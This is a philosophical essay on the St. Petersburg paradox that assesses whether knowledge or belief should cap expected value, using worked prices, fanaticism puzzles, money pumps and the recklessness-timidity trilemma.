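Cramér considered an upper limit too, and wrote that 20 million coins would please him no more than 10 million. If no prize is worth more to you than 10 million dollars, the price is 24.19 dollars. The first 23 flips contribute a dollar each, and the small chance of a longer run contributes the other 1.19. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a rational person's utility must have a limit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the best-known axioms for expected utility imply one. The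 crucial axiom, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is worse than B. When A has infinite expected utility, no such gamble exists, because any chance of A makes the gamble better than B.

A limit on utility can hide differences that matter. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives an example in which utility never exceeds 100. One option is worth 100,000 and another 10,000, but both have a utility of almost exactly 100, so a 51 percent chance of the second beats a 49 percent chance of the first. A much higher limit would avoid this but, as Kosonen notes in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. A limit is also hard to defend when the prizes are lives saved, since the last person rescued matters as much as the first.

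The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that anyone offering the game was a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. If the bank has a billion dollars and hands over all of it when the prize is larger, the game is worth $30.86. A trillion dollars raises this only to $40.82. But this limit applies only to some versions of the game, and the prizes could be something other than money, such as days in heaven. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson add that the expected value is still infinite if there is even one chance in a billion that the bank can pay any prize, however large, because a billionth of infinity is infinite.

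The remaining reply is to ignore very improbable outcomes. Nicolaus Bernoulli's limit of five tosses makes the game worth 5 dollars. The naturalist Buffon put the limit at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day, a risk that sensible people ignore. The chance that the game ends on the thirteenth flip is 1 in 8,192, which counts, but the chance that it ends on the fourteenth is 1 in 16,384, which does not, so the price is 13 dollars. Condorcet's limit of 1 in 144,768 gives 17 dollars, and the philosopher Bradley Monton's limit of 1 in 2 quadrillion gives 50.

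These limits look arbitrary, and the price they give depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose someone also tosses an unrelated coin seven times and we include the results in our description of each outcome. Each outcome of the game splits into 128 equally probable ones, so Buffon's limit now excludes everything after the sixth flip, and the price drops from 13 dollars to 6. With thirteen extra tosses, every outcome is below the limit and the game is worth nothing.

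Buffon could answer that outcomes with the same prize should count as one. That deals with the extra tosses, but not with a raffle in which each of 20,000 tickets wins a slightly different prize of about 100 dollars. Each prize has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so under his rule a ticket certain to win about 100 dollars would be worth nothing.

### Hong's two premises

In *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024), Hong argues for ignoring long runs by applying two ideas from epistemology to decision theory: that knowledge should guide action, and that people know many non-trivial things.

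The first idea conflicts with a common view of rational choice, which Hawthorne and Stanley describe in *Knowledge and Action* (2008). On this view, what a person should do depends only on her credences and utilities, not on what she knows. But people often mention knowledge when they criticise choices. If a hiker leaves her coat at home and it happens not to rain, a friend can still complain, "You didn't know it would stay dry." A defender of the common view can take this to mean that the hiker was not confident enough, so such remarks don't settle the matter.

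The St. Petersburg game provides a better argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the paradox includes the principle, which is hard to deny, that it is not rational to pay more for something than you know you will receive. If you know that the coin will land heads within seven flips, you know that you will receive at most 128 dollars, so you should not pay 129. Anyone who accepts this principle, and accepts that people can know such things about coins, must reject the infinite price, whatever they think about utility.

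The second idea matters because someone who knew only what was certain could not leave out any outcomes when pricing the game, since it has some chance of continuing past any given flip. Hong's premise is compatible with his Socraticism, on which nobody knows many independent things together, because pricing one game requires only one piece of knowledge about one coin.

The decision rule has two steps. Kosonen states it as conditioning on what you know and then maximizing expected utility. If K is everything you know, the value of an option is

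Σ P(s | K) × V(s)

where s ranges over the possible states of the world and V(s) is what the option yields in state s. A state that you know does not obtain gets a probability of zero, even if, as Baker stresses, you have some credence in it. The remaining probabilities grow in proportion so that they add up to 1.

In *A Note on Knowledge-First Decision Theory and Practical Adequacy*, Comesaña derives the rule from Williamson's thesis that a person's evidence is what they know, together with the usual advice to consider every state compatible with the evidence. (He later argues that the rule excludes states it should not.) Hong rejects Williamson's thesis in his work on the preface, so he must assume the link between knowledge and action as a separate premise.

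### What the game is worth

To calculate the prices below, we apply the decision rule to what the question-relative rule lets you believe about the coin, and for now we treat those beliefs as knowledge.

Suppose you believe that heads will come within m flips. Each of the first m flips originally contributed 1 dollar. Conditioning divides each contribution by the probability of what you believe, which gives a price of

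m ÷ (1 − (½)ᵐ)

For seven flips this is 7 ÷ (127/128), or 7.06 dollars, and for four flips it is 4 ÷ (15/16), or 4.27 dollars. Nicolaus and Buffon dropped the later terms without conditioning, which would give 7 and 4 dollars.

| Minimum probability for belief | Strongest belief | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Heads within 4 flips | 4.27 |
| 0.95 | Heads within 5 flips | 5.16 |
| 0.99 | Heads within 7 flips | 7.06 |
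| 0.999 | Heads within 10 flips | 10.01 |
| 0.9999 | Heads within 14 flips | 14.00 |
| 0.999999 | Heads within 20 flips | 20.00 |

The price rises by about a dollar each time the tolerated chance of error halves. If belief requires a probability of at least 0.9999, the tolerated chance of error is 1 in 10,000, the same as Buffon's limit, but the price is 14 dollars instead of 13. Buffon compared the probability of each outcome with his limit separately, while under the rule for belief the limit applies to the total probability of the excluded outcomes. Games lasting more than thirteen flips have a total probability of 1 in 8,192, which is above the limit, so the fourteenth flip must be included.

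Adding up also keeps irrelevant detail from changing the price. If your question includes the seven extra tosses, you still believe that heads will come within seven flips, and the price is still 7.06 dollars. In the raffle with 20,000 slightly different prizes, every answer is equally probable, so you exclude none and value the ticket at about 100 dollars.

The exact minimum has little effect on the price here. A person who tolerates a hundred times less error than you do will pay about 7 dollars more. But this depends on the prizes doubling as their chances halve. With Menger's prizes and no allowance for the diminishing value of money, the price is about 4,400 dollars if you believe that heads will come within four flips, and about 2.7 × 10³⁶ dollars if you believe only that it will come within seven. So limiting expected value by belief makes the price finite, but not always reasonable.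 The two replies work better together than separately, since a player with logarithmic utility who believes that heads will come within seven flips would pay 133 dollars for Menger's game.

They also come close to what people offer. In Neugebauer's first experiment, people seemed to ignore outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less, which leaves five flips and a price of 5.16 dollars. Hayden and Platt's adjusted median bids of 3 to 3.50 dollars were below the price for even four flips. Combining four flips with Bernoulli's logarithm gives a price of 3.32 dollars, which is within that range. This agreement is suggestive, but it is easy to match one number with two adjustable assumptions.

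### How the question changes the price

So far the question has been on which flip heads will first come. Other questions give very different prices:

| Question | Price if the minimum is 0.91 | Price if the minimum is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| On which flip will heads first come? | 4.27 | 7.06 |
| Will the game pay more than 100 dollars? | 6.10 | Infinite |
| Will it take more than 20 flips? | 20.00 | 20.00 |
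| Will it take more than 1,000 flips? | 1,000.00 | 1,000.00 |
| Will the first flip land heads? | Infinite | Infinite |

The game pays more than 100 dollars only if the first six flips all land tails, so it has a 0.984 probability of paying 100 dollars or less. If the minimum probability you require for belief is 0.91, you believe that heads will come within six flips, and the game is worth 6.10 dollars. If your minimum is 0.99, you can't rule out either possibility, so runs of tails of any length remain possible and the expected value is infinite again.

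If the question is whether the game will take more than 20 flips, you can rule out that it will, but you then have to count all 20 flips when pricing it. A seller could make the game worth as much as they liked by asking about a longer run.

This dependence is a worse problem for pricing than it was for belief. When a conversation moves from one page of a book to the whole book, "believes" may well change its meaning, and that does no harm. But a ticket should not become more valuable because someone mentions 1,000 flips. If belief or knowledge is to set prices, the decision, rather than the conversation, has to determine the question.

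A natural proposal is to ask what the option will pay. Each flip of the St. Petersburg coin has its own prize, so this question has the same answers as the one about flips, and the price is 7.06 dollars if the minimum probability is 0.99. But the proposal can make an ordinary lottery ticket worthless. Suppose one of a million tickets wins 500,000 dollars, so yours has an expected value of 50 cents. If the question is which ticket will win, you can't rule out your own, and it keeps its value. Under the proposal, the question is what your ticket will pay. There are only two answers, and "nothing" is almost certain, so the ticket is priced at zero.

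Many people would accept that a lottery ticket is worthless. Fewer would accept that it is worth paying nothing to avoid Gibbon's lottery, in which one of 10,000 ticket holders dies. That conclusion follows if you ask only what will happen to you, because you can then believe that you will survive. If you ask which ticket will come up, you can't rule out that it will be yours.

### Fanaticism and related puzzles

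Hong presents knowledge-first decision theory as a way to avoid fanaticism in the St. Petersburg game and related puzzles, and as a new and well-motivated reason to discount small probabilities. The best-known related puzzle is Pascal's Mugging. A stranger promises you an astronomical reward if you hand over your wallet. Your credence that he can deliver is tiny but not zero, so if the promise is large enough, handing it over has the higher expected value. But if you know that he has no such powers, you can leave out the state in which he delivers. Baker finds this plausible. Making the promise larger then doesn't help the mugger, because the reward is multiplied by a probability of zero.

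The same reasoning answers Hájek and Smithson's point about the bank. If you know that a stranger on the street can't pay unlimited prizes, their offer is no longer infinitely valuable, despite the remaining one-in-a-billion chance that they can.

Rethink Priorities defends a different reason for rounding down. Evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and people then sometimes have good reason to treat that probability as zero. This reason fits the mugger, since nobody could say whether the chance that he is honest is 1 in 10²⁰ or 1 in 10³⁰. It fits the coin less well, because if you know that the coin is fair, the chance that heads first comes on flip 100 is exactly 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Hong's reason still applies there, because knowledge can exclude an outcome even when its probability is definite.

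How far this goes depends on what people can know. If you ask which ticket will win a fair lottery with 10²⁰ tickets, you can't know that yours will lose. A large enough prize would then make your ticket better than any given certain good, which is fanaticism again. You avoid this only if you can know that your ticket will lose, as you can if you ask instead what it will pay. Asking which ticket will win therefore means that you can't rule out Gibbon's danger, but it also leads back to fanaticism.

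Kosonen retells a case that tests the rule more severely. You have one year to live, and the devil offers you ten happy years with a probability of 0.999, and otherwise immediate death. You agree. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Every offer looks better than the last. If you accept 50,000 of them, your chance of surviving is less than 1 in 10²¹.

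Suppose your minimum is 0.99 and you consider only whether each offer would succeed. You treat the first ten offers as certain to succeed, and the tenth is worth ten billion years. After that you treat both success and death as possible, but a tenfold gain easily makes up for a slightly smaller chance of success, so you keep accepting. At offer 4,603 the chance of success first falls below 1 percent, so you believe that this offer would kill you and you refuse it.

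You are therefore left with offer 4,602 and a 99 percent chance of immediate death. Strictly speaking this is not fanaticism, since no larger prize would tempt you further, but it is still reckless, because you could have had a 99 percent chance of ten billion years. Refusing offer 4,603 is also odd, since its prize is ten times larger than the last and its probability is lower by only one part in a thousand. Kosonen shows that fanaticism follows if a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a tiny fall in its probability, and if "better than" is transitive. Knowledge-first decision theory avoids this conclusion because it implies that the first principle fails at offer 4,603.

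Raising the minimum only makes you stop later. At 0.999999, you would accept offers until your chance of survival was about one in a million. Lowering it makes you stop sooner, but also makes you ignore chances that deserve attention. Kosonen compares a charity that saves one life for certain with another that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. With a minimum of 0.99, you believe that the second will save nobody, so you choose the first, although the second saves ten lives on average.

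Baker also points out that the theory helps only people who have the relevant knowledge. We may know that the mugger is a fraud, but we do not know that every moral theory with enormous stakes is false. A person who gives such a theory a small credence can't leave it out of the calculation, and its stakes may dominate their every choice.

### Pricing by belief and pricing by knowledge

A price based on belief is the same however the coin will land. If we replace belief with each of the earlier definitions of knowledge, the price changes with a fact that nobody can yet see:

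| First heads actually comes on | Hong's definition | Williamson's version | Stalnaker's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 4.27 | 7.06 | 7.06 |
| Flip 2 | 5.16 | 8.03 | 7.06 |
| Flip 5 | 8.03 | 11.01 | 7.06 |
| Flip 20 | 23.00 | 26.00 | 20.00 |

The prices are in dollars. The first column uses the definition and the factor of ten from Hong's work on the preface, and the other two use a minimum of 0.99. On Hong's definition, the price rises with the length of the run, but only slightly compared with the prize. A player who is about to win over a million dollars on flip 20 should pay at most 23 dollars.

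Suppose someone offers you the game for 6 dollars, and Hong's definition is correct. If heads will first come on flip 1 or 2, the game is worth less than 6 dollars to you and you should refuse. If it will come on flip 3 or later, the game is worth at least 6.10 dollars and you should buy. You can't find out which. Even if heads will come on the first flip, for all you know it will come on any of the first four, so for all you know the right price could be anything from 4.27 to 7.06 dollars.

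A defender can say that people often can't tell what they ought to do, and that a theory of rational choice need not give instructions. This position is respectable, but it gives up part of the first premise's appeal, because "Knowledge should guide action" suggests that a person can use the guidance. Pricing by belief, by contrast, gives a figure that you can work out before you pay.

Belief has the opposite weakness in that it can be false. With a minimum probability of 0.99 for belief, the game runs past the seventh flip one time in 128, and the price of 7.06 dollars then leaves out the actual outcome. Knowledge never does this, because it can't rule out what actually happens. The difference hardly matters to a buyer, since a longer run only means a larger prize. But a seller who believes that heads will come within seven flips would sell the game for 8 dollars, expecting to keep 94 cents,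 and would have a 1 in 128 chance of owing at least 256 dollars. On Williamson's version, the seller should accept 8 dollars only if the first flip will land heads.

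## Checking whether belief or knowledge should limit expected value

The seller's risk does not depend on enormous prizes. A decision rule that leaves out every possibility a person believes or knows to be false will recommend some bets that hardly anyone would take.

### Extreme bets

Suppose you win a penny if heads comes within seven flips and lose 1,000 dollars if it takes longer. The chance of losing is 1 in 128, so by your credences the bet is worth

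127/128 × 0.01 − 1/128 × 1,000 = −7.80 dollars

If you leave out the longer runs, however, the bet is worth a penny, even if you were staking your house. Going by your credences, you should stake no more than 1.27 dollars.

The rule also makes you turn down excellent bets. You would not pay a penny for a ticket that wins $1 million if the coin takes more than seven flips, although the ticket's expected value is $7,812.50. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) includes this among the problems with excluding improbable states, along with the problem that people stop caring how improbable an excluded disaster is or how bad it would be.

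The same thing happens with ordinary knowledge. In *How to act on what you know*, Heil (2024) describes a game in which you earn a jelly bean for each correct answer about Roman history and get an extremely painful electric shock for each wrong one, but may decline to answer. You know that Caesar was born in 100 BC, though you are not absolutely certain of it. Heil gives the jelly bean a value of 1 and the shock a value of −1,000. If you leave out the possibility that you are wrong, answering is worth 1, so you should answer. If you include that possibility and your credence that you are right is 0.99, answering is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so you should decline.

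A defender of the rule can point out that if you know heads will come within seven flips, you can't lose the bet on the coin, because whatever you know is true. On Williamson's version of knowledge, with a minimum of 0.99, you know this only if the first flip will land heads. If it will land tails, you should refuse the bet under the rule. Following the rule therefore never loses you money, but if you could tell when the rule favors accepting, you could bet on the first flip instead.

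A better reply is that standard expected-value reasoning also recommends some extreme bets. Heil cites Williamson's example of a bet in which you win a carrot if a complex logical truth is true and die by torture if it is false. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so expected value favours the bet, but few people would risk having made a mistake in their reasoning. Other theories therefore share part of the problem, but the probabilities in the logical case do not represent the danger of a mistake, whereas in the coin case they represent the danger exactly and the rule discards that information.

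### Knowledge that shrinks when the stakes rise

Comesaña argues that if people can know things by induction, knowledge-first decision theory makes them rule out states that they should consider. He suggests that you know a claim only if it is practically adequate for you, which roughly means that taking it for granted would not change what you should choose. Suppose someone offers you a bet in which you win a penny if a coin lands heads within seven flips and lose 1,000 dollars if it doesn't. You should refuse this bet, but taking it for granted that the coin will land heads within seven flips would make you accept. So on this view, you do not know that it will while you are considering the bet.

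This deals with the extreme bets, but it also seems to undo the solution to the St. Petersburg game. Suppose someone offers you the game for 10 dollars, and your utility is proportional to the prize. If you take it for granted that heads will come within seven flips, the game is worth 7.06 dollars and you should refuse. If you don't, its expected value is infinite and you should buy. Since taking this for granted changes what you should choose, you don't know it, and you should buy. The same argument works for any price above 7.06 dollars. Below that price, you should buy either way. So if we measure practical adequacy by expected value, knowledge can limit the price you should pay only when the limit doesn't affect your choice.

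Practical adequacy also causes trouble for closure. In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) defends an interest-relative theory, on which whether a person knows something depends partly on the choices they face. He discusses a problem that Adam Zweber raised in 2016 and Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne raised separately in 2019. Weatherson's example comes from a Bob Dylan song in which Frankie Lee may choose a banknote from a roll of tens.

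Suppose there are ten notes, each with an independent 0.99 chance of being genuine, and a counterfeit is worth nothing. Every note has an expected value of 9.90 dollars, so Frankie is indifferent between them. If he takes it for granted that the third note is genuine, its expected value rises to 10 dollars and he should choose it. That changes his preferences, so he doesn't know that the third note is genuine, and the same goes for each of the others. But if he takes it for granted that all ten are genuine, they are all worth 10 dollars and he is indifferent again. Practical adequacy therefore allows him to know that all ten are genuine without knowing it of any one of them.

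If the notes lie in a row and each takes a cent's worth more effort to reach than the one before, Frankie can know that the nearest note is genuine. He still can't know that any of the others is genuine, although his evidence about each note is the same.

Weatherson answers the closure problem by adding a requirement for knowledge. If Frankie knows something, then taking it for granted must leave him able to reach the same choice in the same way. He is normally indifferent because the risks of forgery are equal, but if he takes it for granted that all the notes are genuine, he doesn't have to think about risk at all. So he doesn't know that they are all genuine. This restores closure, but it also means that Frankie knows even less.

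To avoid that scepticism, Weatherson denies that Frankie should maximize expected utility. Careful decisions take time and effort, so it is often rational to save both by ignoring a small risk. Shoppers routinely do this when they take the nearest can of chickpeas. If Frankie rationally ignores the risk of forgery, taking the notes to be genuine does not change his choice, so he can know that they are genuine.

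Another way to deal with extreme bets is to require more secure knowledge when the stakes are higher, an approach Heil attributes to Williamson and Moritz Schulz. In early versions, more secure knowledge is what you know that you know. On Williamson's account of the coin, if the first flip will land heads, you know that heads will come within seven flips, but the strongest claim you know that you know is that it will come within thirteen. If you rely only on this more secure claim, you will risk at most $1.29 to win a penny on a bet that heads comes within seven flips.

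This approach still gives the game a finite price. The price is 7.06 dollars if you rely on everything you know, 13.00 if you rely only on what you know that you know, and 19.00 at the next level. But it is hard to decide which level applies. If large possible gains raise the stakes, no level is high enough for a game with unlimited prizes. If only losses count, someone who buys the game for 8 dollars can lose at most 6 and may rely on ordinary knowledge, but a seller could owe any amount, so no level would be high enough for them.

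Heil rejects this approach for other reasons and proposes Flexible Fallibilism, a view on which the stakes affect how people rely on what they know. His version uses a generalised form of conditioning and gives the intuitive answer about the jelly bean. But if such a theory gives the longer runs even a billionth of their original weight, the expected value of the St. Petersburg game is infinite again.

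### Repricing after the first flip

Even a buyer who never meets an extreme bet has a problem once the game begins. Suppose your minimum is 0.99, so you value the game at 7.06 dollars. If the first flip lands heads, it pays 2 dollars. If it lands tails, you face a new game with every prize doubled. You again believe that heads will come within the next seven flips, so the game is now worth 2 × 7.06, or 14.11 dollars before rounding. Its average value after the first flip is therefore

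½ × 2 + ½ × 14.11 = 8.06 dollars

You value the game at $7.06 now but can predict that in a moment you will value it at a dollar more on average. Conditioning on your belief makes heads on the first flip slightly more probable than tails, but using those probabilities lowers that average only to $8.01.

Your prices before the flip are inconsistent with your prices after it, although each set is consistent on its own. A dealer can profit from this. Suppose you own the game and the dealer buys it for 7.50 dollars. The dealer also pays you 10 cents to bet 6 dollars, at even odds, that the first flip will land tails. If it does, the dealer offers to sell you the game back for 14 dollars. By your valuations, you should accept each offer when you receive it.

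| | First flip heads | First flip tails |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the game | +7.50 | +7.50 |
| Payment for taking the bet | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Result of the bet | −6.00 | +6.00 |
| Buying the game back | 0 | −14.00 |
| What you end up with | 1.60 dollars | The game, minus 0.40 dollars |
| If you had kept the game | 2.00 dollars | The game |

You end up 40 cents worse off however the coin lands. Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the idea with someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. That person will pay to make a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with.

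The problem does not come from the number seven, or even from belief. Suppose you value a new game at p dollars, and at twice as much when all the prizes double. For the two valuations to agree, p would have to satisfy

p = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2p = 1 + p

No finite expected payoff for the St. Petersburg game equals the average of its expected payoffs after the first flip. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility avoids this problem because doubling every prize adds only one unit of utility. The game's expected utility is 2 before the first flip. Afterwards it is 1 if the flip landed heads and 3 if it landed tails, for an average of 2.

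Keeping your original belief whatever happened would also avoid the problem, but after six tails you would then pay up to 128 dollars for the game, which is a worse mistake.

Planning ahead helps only a little. If you expect to buy the game back for 14 dollars, you can refuse to sell it. But you may then pay to avoid a later offer that you could decline. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives an example with two lottery tickets. Ticket A wins a great prize if you guess all seven numbers, and ticket B wins a modest one if you guess at least five. You know that A won't win, but you don't know that B won't. You hold B, and if you guess five numbers correctly, someone will offer to exchange it for A. By then you will no longer know that A won't win, so you will accept. Because you now consider A worthless, you pay to prevent the offer.

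Even if people who know something always know that they know it, this may not be enough to save the theory, as Kosonen suggests it might be. Suppose that heads will first come on flip 2 in the St. Petersburg game. On Stalnaker's version of knowledge, you know at the start that heads will come within seven flips, and you know that you know this. After the first tails, you know only that it will come within eight, so knowing that you know something does not guarantee that you will still know it later.

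People who assign the game an infinite value are not consistent over time either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes James Joyce's observation that anyone who does so must prefer the game to every prize it could pay. They would therefore pay to hand back whatever they won and play again, and they could predict this before the first game. So repricing is a serious fault, but it gives no reason to prefer unlimited expected value.

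### Small risks that add up

Makinson's author can lose money even if her beliefs never change. Suppose the reader offers her the earlier bet, in which she wins 10 dollars or loses 10,000, on each of the book's 1,000 claims separately. If the minimum probability for belief is 0.91, she believes each claim when she considers it alone, so she accepts every bet. If the book contains ten errors, the expected number, she loses 90,100 dollars overall (990 × 10 − 10 × 10,000 = −90,100).

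If the reader offers all the bets as a package, the author can ask how many claims are false. She then believes that between 5 and 15 are, and even five errors would cost her a net 40,050 dollars, so she refuses. The question-relative rule gets this right, but it also lets her accept every bet separately.

Treating the bets as one decision works if a reader offers them all at once, but the risks of ordinary life arrive one at a time. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of having a crash in which a seat belt would save her life. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such crash is about two in three. If she asks each morning whether it will happen that day, she can believe that it won't and leave the belt off. She could instead decide on a policy for all thirty years, but on the last morning only that day's risk would remain, so she would again have no reason to wear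 the belt.

Some decisions also have to take account of what other people do. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 200 chance, and firing has a small cost. If every operator ignores their own chance of success, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, whereas the chance of stopping it is 0.993 if they all fire.

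If the operators considered what they would achieve together, each of the thousand would fire, but an operator with the only system would not. This seems the wrong way round. The lone operator has a 1 in 200 chance of making the difference. If the other 999 fire, the last operator has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance, because at least one of the others will almost certainly succeed.

### What every theory of tiny chances gives up

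Any rule that ignores small probabilities faces similar difficulties, whether or not it appeals to knowledge. Monton defends such a rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that in situations like the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's Mugging, people who maximize expected utility have a high probability of needlessly ending up poor and near death.

The arithmetic supports him. Someone who plays the St. Petersburg game a million times will typically win a little over 20 dollars per game. At 100 dollars per game, the player will very probably lose nearly 80 million dollars. This weakens the usual argument that maximizing expected value is the best policy in the long run, because the player would have to keep playing for an unimaginably long time before the policy was likely to pay off.

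Critics often object that Monton's approach conflicts with dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option that is never worse than another and might be better. Kosonen cites Isaacs (2016) as one of several philosophers who discuss this conflict. For example, a version of the St. Petersburg game might pay nothing if the first seven flips all land tails. If you believe that heads will come within seven flips, you value this version and the full game equally, at $7.06. But the full game never pays less, and one time in 128 it pays at least $256 more.

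You could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, and so choose the full game. But if someone added a penny to the capped game, the two games would no longer be tied. You would then prefer the capped game, and give up a 1 in 128 chance of at least 256 dollars.

Alan Hájek and Harris Nover use dominance to defend the infinite price. The full game is at least as good as any capped game, and a capped game's expected value exceeds any given finite price if the cap is high enough, so the full game is worth more than any finite price. Anyone who accepts dominance but rejects this argument has to deny that the game capped at 100 flips is worth its expected value of 100 dollars. Denying this seems reasonable to most people, so part of the disagreement is about finite gambles rather than infinity.

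Some of the other problems have technical solutions. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, gives another example in which every possible outcome is too improbable to count, as in the raffle that Buffon's rule makes worthless. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, formulate a better rule, which they call tail discounting, that ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties. With a threshold of 0.01, the simplest version keeps the first seven flips of the St. Petersburg game and values it at 7.06 dollars, the same price that belief gives.

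Beckstead and Thomas nonetheless reject tail discounting as a solution. The devil's offers of longer and longer life come from their paper, which uses them to show that every theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless (their word for fanatical), timid or non-transitive. On a timid theory, a tiny fall in the probability of a prize sometimes outweighs any increase in its size, as it does for someone who refuses offer 4,603.

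One of their arguments against timidity is a particular problem for belief-limited choice. In this version, the probabilities are adjusted to a minimum of 0.99. A raffle has a 0.0101 chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000 lives, but the new model has a 2 percent chance of malfunctioning, in which case it saves 999. Each later model saves ten times as many lives as the last when it works and one fewer when it malfunctions, so the next saves 100,000 or 998. Every change seems a clear improvement.

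Suppose you ask how many lives the raffle will save. After 999 changes, the probability that it will save nobody is 0.9899, just below your minimum for belief. You therefore can't rule out that the machine will work, and you value the raffle at about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives. After one more change, the machine saves nobody when it malfunctions. That probability rises to 0.9901, so you now believe that the raffle will save nobody, and you value it at zero. The last change meant that the raffle saved one fewer life in an event with a probability of about 1 in 5,000, and ten times as many lives in an event 49 times more probable.

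Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity makes our choices depend on distant events that we cannot affect. Suppose the chance that many happy people will exist in another galaxy is just below 0.01. You could add an equal number of happy people here with a minute probability, if the distant people don't exist. Or you could add vastly more people, with a much higher probability, if they do. The first option can bring the total chance that any of these people will exist to more than 0.01, so you can no longer rule that out. The second doesn't change that chance, so you ignore its benefit and choose the first.

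You could avoid this by considering only the difference your choice makes, but that reasoning led the asteroid operators to do nothing. Russell (2021) examines Beckstead and Thomas's argument in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, and Kosonen draws on his work to explain that a fully general ban on such dependence conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. So the dependence alone does not refute timid theories, though the example is still extreme.

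Reckless theories also have problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that they conflict with some very plausible dominance principles, and that they rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every guaranteed finite one. The trilemma therefore doesn't rule out a role for belief or knowledge in limiting expected value, but it does mean that pointing out how strange the alternatives are isn't enough to defend such a limit.

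### Whether knowledge is a good compromise

Another defence of knowledge-first decision theory is that it seems to combine the strengths of its rivals. If rational choice depended on objective chances, you would be irrational to leave your umbrella at home when rain was likely, even if you didn't know it was. If it depended on whatever people happened to believe, someone convinced that Martians were attacking his mind would be rational to buy large quantities of tin foil. Basing rational choice on knowledge avoids both results, because knowledge depends on what a person has found out and excludes baseless belief.

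Fassio and Gao, in *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, argue that the theory keeps the faults of its rivals without their advantages. In their main example, Grace is searching the dining room for her keys. She looks straight at them, in plain view on an otherwise empty table, but does not come to believe they are there. She knows only that she left them somewhere in the room. Given that knowledge, the keys are no more likely to be on the table than anywhere else in the room, so according to the theory she is rational to keep searching elsewhere. Fassio and Gao find this as hard to accept as the case of the tin foil, though they acknowledge that some philosophers disagree.

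A defender might say that seeing the keys destroys some of what Grace knew, but losing knowledge would not make the table any more probable. The theory could instead use everything Grace is in a position to know, which would include the location of the keys. Fassio and Gao reply with a version of the preface problem: someone can be in a position to know each of two claims without being in a position to know both together, so it is unclear which claims to use.

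The example is less of a problem for a theory that limits choice by what people ought to believe. Grace's evidence includes what she can see, so she ought to believe that the keys are on the table, whether or not she does. But such a theory is no better at handling extreme bets or changes over time.

Fassio and Gao treat knowledge-first decision theory as a competitor to the simpler principle that people may rely on what they know when they reason. In a brief reply defending the role of knowledge, Heil thinks that the two complement each other, because the decision theory determines which actions are rational and the principle determines whether a person chose one of them for the right reasons. This explains why people mention knowledge in ordinary criticism, but it doesn't help Grace.

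### Leaving choice to credences

The obvious alternative is to let only credences guide choice and to use belief for other purposes. A historian who believes that a treaty dates from 1340 can stop investigating the date, report it to other people and use it to plan her next chapter. When a bet or a dangerous decision depends on the date, she can use her credence of 0.99 instead. On this view, the reader's bet is not puzzling, extreme bets are plainly bad, and small risks add up as they should.

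In *Knowledge* (2024), Weatherson argues that this is not how people reason about decisions. Two ice-cream sellers must choose among five evenly spaced locations on a beach, and customers go to the nearer seller. The two end locations are bad choices wherever the other seller goes. If each seller knows that the other won't choose an end, each can rule those locations out and see that the middle is now best. Weatherson concludes that people may ignore possibilities they know won't happen.

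But the sellers don't need to leave any possibilities out. A seller in the middle sells one more ice cream than she would at the location to its left, unless the other seller makes the mistake of going to the left end, in which case she sells one fewer. So the middle is better whenever the probability of that mistake is below one half. Using credences leads to the same choice, and it also works when the other seller is likely to choose badly.

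Weatherson has a better argument from learning. The standard way to change credences is to condition on new evidence, which means giving no weight to possibilities in which the evidence is false. A person who never took anything for granted could not do this. Other rules allow updating on uncertain evidence, but Weatherson doubts that people ever learn the exact probability of one thing without learning something else for sure. Anyone who relies on credences alone therefore still needs to explain what counts as evidence, but they don't have to count everything a person knows. If you see the first flip land tails, you can take that for granted without assuming that heads will come within the next seven flips.

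Perhaps the most natural role for belief is to simplify decisions. Weatherson points out that if you are planning a party for the American football championship, you consider which of the league's 32 teams might win, but not the possibility that none of them will. You could hardly put a value on holding the party in that case, because its value would depend on whether the league had cancelled the final or added a new team. Similarly, the shopper saves time by ignoring the chance that a can of chickpeas has gone bad.

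These simplifications are reasonable because the full calculation would be impossible or would hardly change the decision. In the St. Petersburg game, the calculation is possible because every run of tails has an exact probability and prize, and it matters because leaving out the long runs changes the expected value from infinite to about 7 dollars. So if beliefs only simplify decisions that credences ultimately govern, they cannot justify a finite price. To justify one, they would have to take priority over credences when the two conflict, and that priority produces the extreme bets.

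Someone who lets credences alone guide choice therefore needs another answer to the infinite sum. If they maximize expected utility, Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma leaves them two options. They can cap utility, which gives the game a finite price and keeps its value consistent over time but makes them timid. Or they can leave utility unlimited and be reckless, in which case they should pay any price for a large enough version of the game.
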